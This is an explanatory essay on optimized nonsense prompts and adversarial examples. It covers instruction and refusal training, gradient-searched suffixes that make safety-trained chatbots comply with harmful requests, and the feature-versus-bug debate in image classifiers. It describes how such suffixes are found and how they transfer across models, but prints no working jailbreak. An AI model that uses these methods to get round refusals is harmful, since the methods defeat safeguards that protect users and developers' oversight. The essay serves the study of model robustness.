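# What optimized nonsense prompts reveal about what instruction training taught language models

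## Instruction training, optimized triggers and the question they raise

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to carry out users' requests and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. Since 2019 researchers have used computer search to find short strings, most of them gibberish to a human reader, that push a model towards a response the researchers picked in advance. Some of these strings make a chatbot comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse when they are placed after the request. It would take several more steps of argument to conclude from this that chatbots never learned what their users mean, and learned only surface patterns that usually go along with it.

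### From text predictor to assistant

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols. The tokens then pass through a series of layers, usually several dozen. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), written for psychologists, explains that each layer computes an internal state for every position in the text. This state, called an activation, is a long list of numbers that represents the token and any relevant context. A mechanism called attention supplies the context by moving information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes the next token of its reply from the last layer's activation at the last position.

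Because information flows only forwards, a request can influence the reply only through the positions after it. These include the positions of any string added after the request.

Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of the work. A model that has only been pretrained does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human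 feedback*, write that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Instruction training addresses that difference. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, describe its simplest form, in which the developer collects requests with suitable answers and trains the pretrained model on them. They put every example into one format, with a special token before the user's words, another before the assistant's and a third to close the reply. Fixed tokens like these make up the chat template. Training adjusts the model to predict only the reply, with the request as context. Anything the model learns about requests therefore comes indirectly, through the replies. Laubrock cites comparisons of models before and after chat training that found many of the changes concentrated at the template tokens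 between request and reply.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a longer procedure that became standard. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the company's pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The trained models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although the training data contained very few examples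 of either. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had generalised the notion of following instructions. This is early evidence that instruction training teaches more than narrow reflexes.

Later recipes keep this outline but rely much less on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. For the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer in each pair from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model, without anyone comparing the two. Reinforcement learning followed, largely with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

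Refusal takes up a small part of even this shorter stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that when about 5% of the training examples show a refusal, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. It is less clear what the model learns from so few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, each answered with a stock apology followed by a reason. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in two test sets. It also refused most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, including a question about how to blow up a balloon, and properly answered only 39% and 41% of such requests in two other test sets.

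Kim and Kim then removed the apology and kept the reason. Trained on these replies, the same model answered 71% and 60% of the harmless look-alikes, and complied with 2% of harmful requests on one set and 6% on the other. Since the requests were the same in both versions, the difference must come from the form of the replies. When "blow up" already predicts a stock refusal, training does little to teach the model the difference between blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon. Instruction training can therefore make refusals depend on surface wording, to a degree that varies with the examples.

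### Optimized triggers

An optimized trigger is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that makes a model produce a chosen behaviour. The search changes tokens and keeps the changes that make the chosen response more likely. It does not select for readable text, so the triggers are usually unreadable. A trigger placed after a user's request is called a suffix.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that would work on any input from a dataset. They mostly targeted small models, each built for one task. Placing the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" before favourable film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a task where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the single word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of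 the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Six tokens made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. The same string also worked on a larger version of GPT-2 that it had not been optimized for, an effect known as transfer.

A year later, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same sort of search in *AutoPrompt* to measure what pretrained models already contain, because they suspected that hand-written prompts gave too low an estimate. For judging film reviews, their best prompt for the model RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each review. It reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for a sensible hand-written prompt. On a test of factual recall, models answered 43.3% of questions correctly with machine-made prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts. Optimized strings can therefore improve a model's performance as well as disrupt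 it. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, called it paradoxical that a model trained to reproduce the statistics of language responds better to input that lies far outside them.

In 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson found a suffix that makes chat models with safety training produce objectionable content in response to a wide range of requests, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The group had developed its methods on openly available models and was surprised that they also got past the safeguards of closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, The New York Times reported in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023). The phenomenon extends beyond breaking refusals. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023)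 showed that many ordinary prompts have an unreadable counterpart that elicits similar behaviour, and that these counterparts also transfer between models.

### From gibberish to values in four steps

The argument from these strings to a worry about human values runs as follows.

1. A nonsense string controls what the model does.
2. So the model relies on features of its input that have no meaning.
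3. So it does not grasp what its users intend.
4. So values that developers teach by the same methods will come out wrong.

Each step can fail independently of the others. The first holds only if the string has more effect than a random string of the same length (the random control) and is really nonsense, not just unreadable at first sight. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) marked by hand the tokens of a machine-made prompt that looked important, while looking at the model's output. In the experiment, the tokens they marked were much harder to replace without changing the output.

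A semantic feature is a property of the input that a model uses and that a human reader would count as part of its meaning, such as the fact that a request concerns a weapon. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer on ordinary data but that a small change to the input can reverse. To get from the first step to the second, one has to show that the trigger works through non-robust features, since it might instead work through meaning that people fail to see, or through no feature at all.

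The move from the second step to the third is the weakest because it treats understanding as all or nothing. People misjudge lengths in optical illusions and still see well enough to drive. A model could likewise use semantic features on nearly every request and a meaningless feature on a few strings that only a search would find. A model's output can also fail to reflect information in its activations. Laubrock tested pretrained models on true and false statements, some of them negated. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several models made poor use of that information in their answers. Compliance with a harmful request is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model did not represent the request as harmful. The problem may also be that safety training covered too narrow a range of inputs. Cherepanova and Zou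 (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found that optimized gibberish could elicit harmful text as easily as harmless text, and suggested that safety training had not reached inputs so unlike ordinary language.

The last step groups quite varied methods together as "the same methods." Kim and Kim changed how much a model relied on surface wording by editing the replies in a few hundred examples. A defender of the step can answer that reinforcement learning itself searches for answers that score well, so errors that only a search would find still matter when they are in the reward model. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to triggers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. That limitation would remain even if the model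 understood its users perfectly.

### Three readings of an unreadable string

What a trigger shows about a model depends on why it works, and there are three main candidates.

On the hidden-meaning reading, the string has a meaning that the model can use but people cannot make out. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) defend this reading most directly in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They made unreadable versions of short passages about invented things and asked five models that were not used in the search plain questions about them. The models averaged 80% correct, against 98% with the readable passages and 54% with a version that shuffled the words and added stray symbols, so the unreadable versions clearly preserved some of the content. But the search had selected strings that models could translate back into the original, which favored strings that kept its meaning.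 A search for a suffix that stops a refusal selects only for that effect, and may find strings of a quite different kind.

On the meaningless-feature reading, the string works through a pattern that predicted the right response in training but is not part of what the text means. Wallace and colleagues give the clearest example. In the dataset behind their sentence task, "nobody" had the strongest statistical association of any word with the label "contradiction". Even without a search, words picked from the dataset's statistics alone, such as "no" and "tv", cut one model's accuracy on sentences that did follow to below 4%. Word associations did not fully explain the results on a question-answering task, where strings built from them did little better than a simple baseline. The second step of the argument depends on this reading. "Features" also has this sense in the older dispute over image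 classifiers, whereas Duan and colleagues use the word for hidden meaning.

On the fault reading, the string carries neither a message nor a useful statistical cue. It pushes the network into a state where its processing goes wrong, and refusal happens to be one of the things that fail. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, offer a possible source of such states. Optimized prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the pretraining data, and the network may have been trained too little on them.

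The readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Random strings of equal length | Transfer | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden meaning | No effect; a scrambled version of the readable text keeps part of it | Wide, across developers and sizes | Activations approach those for a readable prompt with the same meaning |
| Meaningless feature | No effect, unless one happens to contain the feature | Good between models with similar training data, weaker elsewhere | Activations that govern the response shift, without resembling those for a readable prompt |
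| Fault | Some succeed as well, often with garbled output | Poor, except between close relatives | Activations or attention leave the range that ordinary text produces |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. If random strings fail to produce the effect, the fault reading is still possible, because a fault can be so rare that only a search would find it. Transfer between models is evidence against a fault peculiar to one network, but it does little to distinguish the other two readings, because models that share training data learn both the same meanings and the same accidental patterns from it.

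Measurements of internal activity have so far given mixed evidence for hidden meaning in optimized prompts. In two small pretrained models, Kervadec and colleagues measured how far different prompts activated the same units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types, such as human and machine-made prompts. This seems to count against hidden meaning, at least in its simplest form. Melamed and colleagues compared what models would predict at each layer from an optimized prompt and from its readable counterpart. In instruction-trained models, the two sets of predictions started out close, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. One could cite the late convergence as evidence for hidden meaning, or the earlier divergence as evidence against it.

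A single string may also fit more than one interpretation. Rakotonirina and colleagues studied ten-token prompts made for a pretrained model and found that they could delete tokens from 73% of them without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens acted as fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords loosely related in meaning to the output. The last token mattered most, and it usually led into the continuation much as a word in ordinary text would.

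## Image classifiers: whether adversarial examples are features or faults

Before anyone searched for suffixes, researchers argued over whether adversarial examples in image classifiers reflect meaningless features or faults. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. Pictures are easier to experiment on than text because a researcher can change every pixel a little, measure the total change exactly, and train a new network from scratch with little computing power to find out what it learns from the altered pictures.

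### Cues that predict well and reverse easily

The definitions that most of the dispute uses come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take the case of two classes, so that the label $y$ of a picture $x$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

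$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. The definitions do not involve meaning, and they involve human perception only through $\Delta$, which researchers usually limit to small changes because people overlook them.

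*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial dataset to show how such features can arise. Suppose each picture supplies 400 weak cues. Given the label, each cue is an independent random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.15 if the label is +1 or −0.15 if it is −1. A single cue has the right sign only 56% of the time. The average of all 400 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average's sign is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

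Suppose someone shifts every cue by 0.3 against the label. The shift is less than a third of a single cue's standard deviation, so no cue looks out of place. But the average now centres on 0.15 in the wrong direction, and the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. Each cue's usefulness, as defined, falls from about 0.15 on ordinary pictures to about −0.15 after the shift.

If each cue shifts by the same amount as before but up or down at random, the shifts nearly cancel in the average, and accuracy stays at about 99.8%. This test is the counterpart of the random control for text triggers. Any classifier that adds up many weak but genuine cues should therefore show a large gap between the effects of optimized and random changes, so such a gap is not evidence of a fault.

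Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong cue, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.3 reduces the cue's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.60, so the cue is robust. A classifier that uses only this cue is right 95% of the time with or without interference. One that also uses the weak cues does better on ordinary pictures and much worse on shifted ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off on their dataset. If the strong cue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures is $e$, its accuracy under the worst shift is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary pictures can be at most 19% accurate on shifted ones. More training data would not help, because the best possible classifier for this dataset is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe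 another dataset without this trade-off, where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, though standard training would still produce a non-robust one.

The usual remedy is adversarial training. At each step, the developer finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. Training therefore minimizes $\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y)\right]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}\left[L(x, y)\right]$, where $L$ is the error, $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its label, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$. Relying on a cue that a permitted change would reverse then no longer reduces the training error.

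*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 94.1% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 0.7% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarially trained network classified 87.8% of unaltered pictures and 61.6% of attacked ones correctly. We would expect the lower accuracy on unaltered pictures if adversarial training had removed some cues that do predict the class.

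### Training on nothing but wrong labels

The artificial dataset shows that non-robust features could explain adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues ran a five-step experiment to test whether real photographs contain such features.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a set of photographs.
2. For each training picture they picked a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sent one class to the same other class.
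3. They altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to the wrong class. To a person it looked the same as before.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the wrong class.
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of the larger ImageNet collection that has nine broad classes. The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers on ordinary test photographs.

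| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class picked by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

To a human eye, every label in the second and third training sets is wrong. Even so, the network trained with the fixed rule classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A network that learned from the visible content of the pictures should do no better than guessing, and worse with a fixed rule. If the rule turned dogs into frogs, for example, it would learn that dogs are frogs and get every dog in the test wrong. The new network can only have learned to classify the photographs correctly from the alterations. Whatever Ilyas and colleagues added to a picture of a dog to move it towards "frog" must also occur in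 ordinary photographs of frogs.

This result is evidence against the view that these adversarial examples exploit an arbitrary weak spot in the first classifier. If they did, the second classifier would have learned a pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain and been useless on the test. The result also can't be explained by the altered pictures somehow encoding the first classifier's weights, since the experiment also worked when the second classifier had a different architecture.

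Gabriel Goh objected that, in the version with random labels, the alterations could add a little of the new class's visible, robust content to a picture, and a network might learn from this "leakage". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this was possible and said that they had designed the fixed-rule version partly for this reason. In that version, the visible content points firmly to a wrong class and a tiny leak cannot outweigh it, so the figures in the third row are the safer evidence. Results vary with the details of the experiment. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 33.4% with a fixed rule and 62.0% with random classes.

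The same features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature in one will often reverse it in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the altered pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

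A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs to contain, as nearly as possible, only the features an adversarially trained network used. A network they then trained normally on these pictures was fairly robust, which suggested that cleaning the data was enough to make a network robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, their network classified 42.2% of pictures correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 3 steps, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. With changes of up to 8 steps, it classified only 2.0% correctly. They argue that the network had rebuilt non-robust features from the cleaned pictures, because robust features are themselves made up of many non-robust ones.

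### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples work through predictive features, but not whether all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make some that do not. He trained ten more classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, then looked for changes to a picture that would make the target classifier choose a given wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one. He reasoned that a change carrying a real feature of the wrong class should affect all the networks, so this requirement would filter such changes out.

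Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the target network but rarely transferred to another. They produced the intended wrong answer in 98.6% of cases on the target and in only 0.8% on a freshly trained network. For examples made by the standard method, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the wrong classes. A new network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. One trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly, well below chance, and gave the wrong class prescribed by the rule for 75.9% of the test photographs. It had learned from the visible content, as one would expect if the alterations contained nothing useful.

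Nakkiran also built a dataset in which adversarial examples can hardly come from non-robust features. It consists of all-black and all-white squares with a little noise, 10% of them labeled wrongly. A simple rule can separate the two colors even if every pixel changes by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such squares until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test square. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels, which forced the network to make sharp distinctions between nearly identical squares.

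He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature, he argues, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, and we learn nothing about a particular dataset from being told that it has them. He seems right about the formal definition, and Ilyas and colleagues grant that their framework does not capture exactly what they have in mind. The objection matters much less for the relabelling experiment, which tests whether a network learns something useful from the alterations and does not depend on the definition.

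In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on useful features that small changes to an image can reverse. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features. The original paper's title did suggest a stronger claim, and by the end the two sides differed mainly in emphasis.

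It was unclear how common each kind was until Crawford and colleagues tried to count them. For every network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. They measured how much the four networks' average prediction changed between the original picture and the altered one, then divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration shifted the four networks' predictions about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it exploited a peculiarity of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

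When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, about 64% of the successful adversarial examples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. Exploiting bugs seems to take smaller changes than altering features, but when the search has room to alter features, it nearly always does. Ordinary photographic variation also helps distinguish bugs from features. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, tilted and recoloured standard adversarial examples, the network still chose the wrong class 95% of the time. With examples made by Nakkiran's method, it returned to the correct class 86% of the time.

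The best evidence that these weaknesses are separate is that sharpness-aware minimization repairs only one of them. This method trains a network to keep its error low even when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.10 at one step from 64% to 28%, but the average change needed to alter a picture's features was 0.013 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for an ordinary network. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

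The counts assume that whatever four sister networks share must be a feature of the data, but networks with the same architecture and training could also share a fault. Crawford and colleagues themselves think the two kinds lie on a continuum.

### Whether the features are about anything

A feature that helps to classify new photographs is a real regularity in the photographs, but it may have little to do with the objects in them. Nakkiran gives the example of aeroplanes, which usually appear against a blue sky. A search for changes that make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane may therefore simply turn the picture bluer. Blueness does predict aeroplanes in such a collection, but it is not part of what an aeroplane is. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, for a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other feature that predicts equally well, and that calling a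 feature brittle reflects a human idea of which pictures are alike.

Two later studies investigated what the non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish accidents of the dataset from small parts of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Either could be predictive and easy to reverse. To tell them apart, Springer and colleagues took a classifier trained on relabelled pictures in which only non-robust features were useful. They tested it on pictures rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should have been useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the classifier should have done no better than guessing.

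The classifier scored 21–23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%, and 24–31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%. To guard against leakage, Springer and colleagues then assigned the wrong classes by a fixed rule, and the scores fell to 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on ImageNet. They count even these lower scores as support for their view, because a classifier that had learned to connect visible content with the wrong class should score below chance.

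The CIFAR-10 effect is small, and most of what the classifier had learned did not carry over to the rebuilt pictures. But some non-robust features seem to be fragments of meaningful ones, which fits well with Crawford and colleagues' suggestion that networks rebuild non-robust features from cleaned pictures. So non-robust features are not necessarily meaningless, and a change that looks like noise to people may act on part of a pattern they would recognize.

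Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are less useful than they had seemed, because a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They tested learning from labels and three tasks that need no labels: recognizing two altered versions of a picture as the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each task, they trained a network on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary pictures on every task. Non-robust features did well when the network learned from labels, but retained only 31% on the worst of the other tasks.

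Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between different architectures that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

Ilyas and colleagues could reply that they defined usefulness by the label, and that a feature can help to tell cats from dogs without helping to fill in missing patches. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from networks trained on labels, which may have favoured features that help predict labels. Their result limits what one can infer from the relabelling experiment but does not overturn it. The features are regular enough to classify new photographs but apparently too narrow to amount to much knowledge of what the photographs show.

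### Superposition as a third account

Another account attributes adversarial examples to how the network stores its features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

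Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and its direction is $\vec f_i$, then feature $j$ appears to be present with strength $a_i\,(\vec f_i \cdot \vec f_j)$ even when it is absent. On ordinary inputs these false signals are few and small, and the network can learn to suppress them. An attacker can make them add up. Fifty features that each overlap with a target by 0.1 and each gain 0.1 in strength will together raise the target by 0.5. If the signs were random, they would typically move it by about 0.07. The 400 weak cues add up in the same way, but these fifty features need have no connection with the target in the data. Each may be meaningful, but they affect the answer only because the network happens to store them in directions that overlap with the target's.

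Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the training data, the more of them such a model stores in superposition. They trained 30 models on data with different degrees of rarity, and the models with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which makes models harder to disrupt, also reduced superposition. In one pair of models they compared closely, the interference between features was on average twice as strong in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

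In real networks they could test only the second direction, because no one knows how to change the amount of superposition in one directly. They used versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained to different strengths. Superposition is also hard to measure in such a network, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features, and used its error as a proxy. The error was consistently lower for more robust networks. Adversarial pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, pictures from a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many, while a weaker one-step attack had almost no effect.

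The toy-model results show causal effects in both directions, evidence that most explanations of adversarial examples lack. The ResNet18 results are weaker because the autoencoder's error could also fall if the activations of robust networks varied along fewer directions, which would not mean that features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes in real networks.

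Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, designed a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network passes this information through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any size of change they tried. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions than classes, the network represented classes in overlapping directions, and adversarial examples appeared. These changes closely matched the directions predicted from the geometry of the overlaps, with a cosine similarity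 of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random changes score 0.

They also offer an explanation for transfer. Features that often occur together interfere with each other if a network stores them close together, so patterns of co-occurrence in the data limit how the network can arrange them. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer almost perfectly without containing any feature of the class they are mistaken for.

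Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered pictures in the relabelling experiment contained interfering combinations of genuine features, from which the new network learned something useful. If networks trained on similar photographs have similar overlaps between features, that might explain the result without non-robust features in the photographs. But neither paper tests this idea, and it is less direct than the original explanation.

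Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but that they have not shown it to be necessary. Their results for real images give some reason for this caution. They trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps between classes in that layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the two directly involved. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks of ordinary width are still easy to attack, so overlaps in the layer before the output cannot be the main reason for their vulnerability. Overlaps in earlier layers may be, but they did not measure those. Strong weight decay, a routine method of keeping weights small, raised the correlation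 to 0.79 in networks without a narrow layer, because it caused them to use fewer dimensions.

### Altered pictures that change what people see

People who argue from adversarial examples that image classifiers lack understanding usually assume that humans are immune to such examples. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this assumption in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed people pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. Each picture had 150,528 pixel values, and the researchers limited how much they altered it, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. They focused on sizes up to 30, because people's answers are stable under random changes of that size.

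Changes of this size designed with an ordinary network had very little effect on people either. But when the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers at size 30 no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, up to the same size, had no such effect. Letting people look for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference to how often the changes disrupted their answers.

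Like networks, people thus give stable answers when an image is changed at random, but their answers shift a lot when optimized changes of the same size are made. This pattern alone can't be evidence that a system doesn't understand what it sees, unless we would say the same of people.

The parallel has limits, however. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, comes to about 0.08 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or 20 steps of 255, while the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 used changes of about 2 steps by the same measure. People also needed changes roughly twice as large as adversarially trained networks did to be disrupted equally often. The altered pictures appear to contain recognizable traces of the new animal, so a person who answers "cat" when shown a dog with cat-like features added may be describing the picture reasonably well. An ordinary network can answer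 "cat" when no one can see any difference. The experiment is evidence against the idea that human categories are stable under every small change, but it does not show that people share this weakness of ordinary networks.

### What carries over to text

The definitions of robust and non-robust features do not carry over as they stand. They require a set of permitted changes, and with pictures there is a natural choice, since small changes leave the content alone. Tokens are discrete. One cannot change a token slightly, only replace it or add another, and a reader can see either. For suffixes one could write the second condition as

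$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{s \in S} y \cdot f(x \oplus s)\right] \ge \gamma$$

where $x \oplus s$ is the request followed by the string $s$, $S$ is the set of permitted strings, and $y$ records whether the model ought to refuse. Everything then depends on $S$. If it contains every string of twenty tokens, it includes some that turn a request for a weapon into a request for advice on preventing its use. The right response changes with them, and a feature that changed accordingly would be working as it should. One would have to leave out strings that alter what the user is asking for. But deciding which strings do so requires a judgement about meaning, and on the hidden-meaning reading that is just what is in dispute for an unreadable suffix.

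In principle, the relabelling experiment has a natural counterpart for language models. One could train a new model on triggers paired with the responses they elicit and test whether it handles ordinary text better. Even without that experiment, the word "nobody" in the sentence task of Wallace and colleagues is a clear case of a useful, non-robust feature in text.

Nakkiran obtained two quite different kinds of adversarial example from the same type of network by changing what the search rewarded. The lesson applies to text with little adjustment. A search for a suffix against a single model may well find faults specific to that model. If researchers keep only the suffixes that work on several models, they discard most of those faults and are left with a biased sample of the ways a model can go wrong.

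The superposition experiments make transfer harder to interpret. Interference is a kind of fault, yet in the synthetic task it transferred almost perfectly between networks whose training data had the same strong correlations. Language models learn from largely overlapping text, so a suffix that works on many of them could be exploiting a shared statistical pattern or a shared arrangement of features. Researchers cannot tell which from transfer rates alone.

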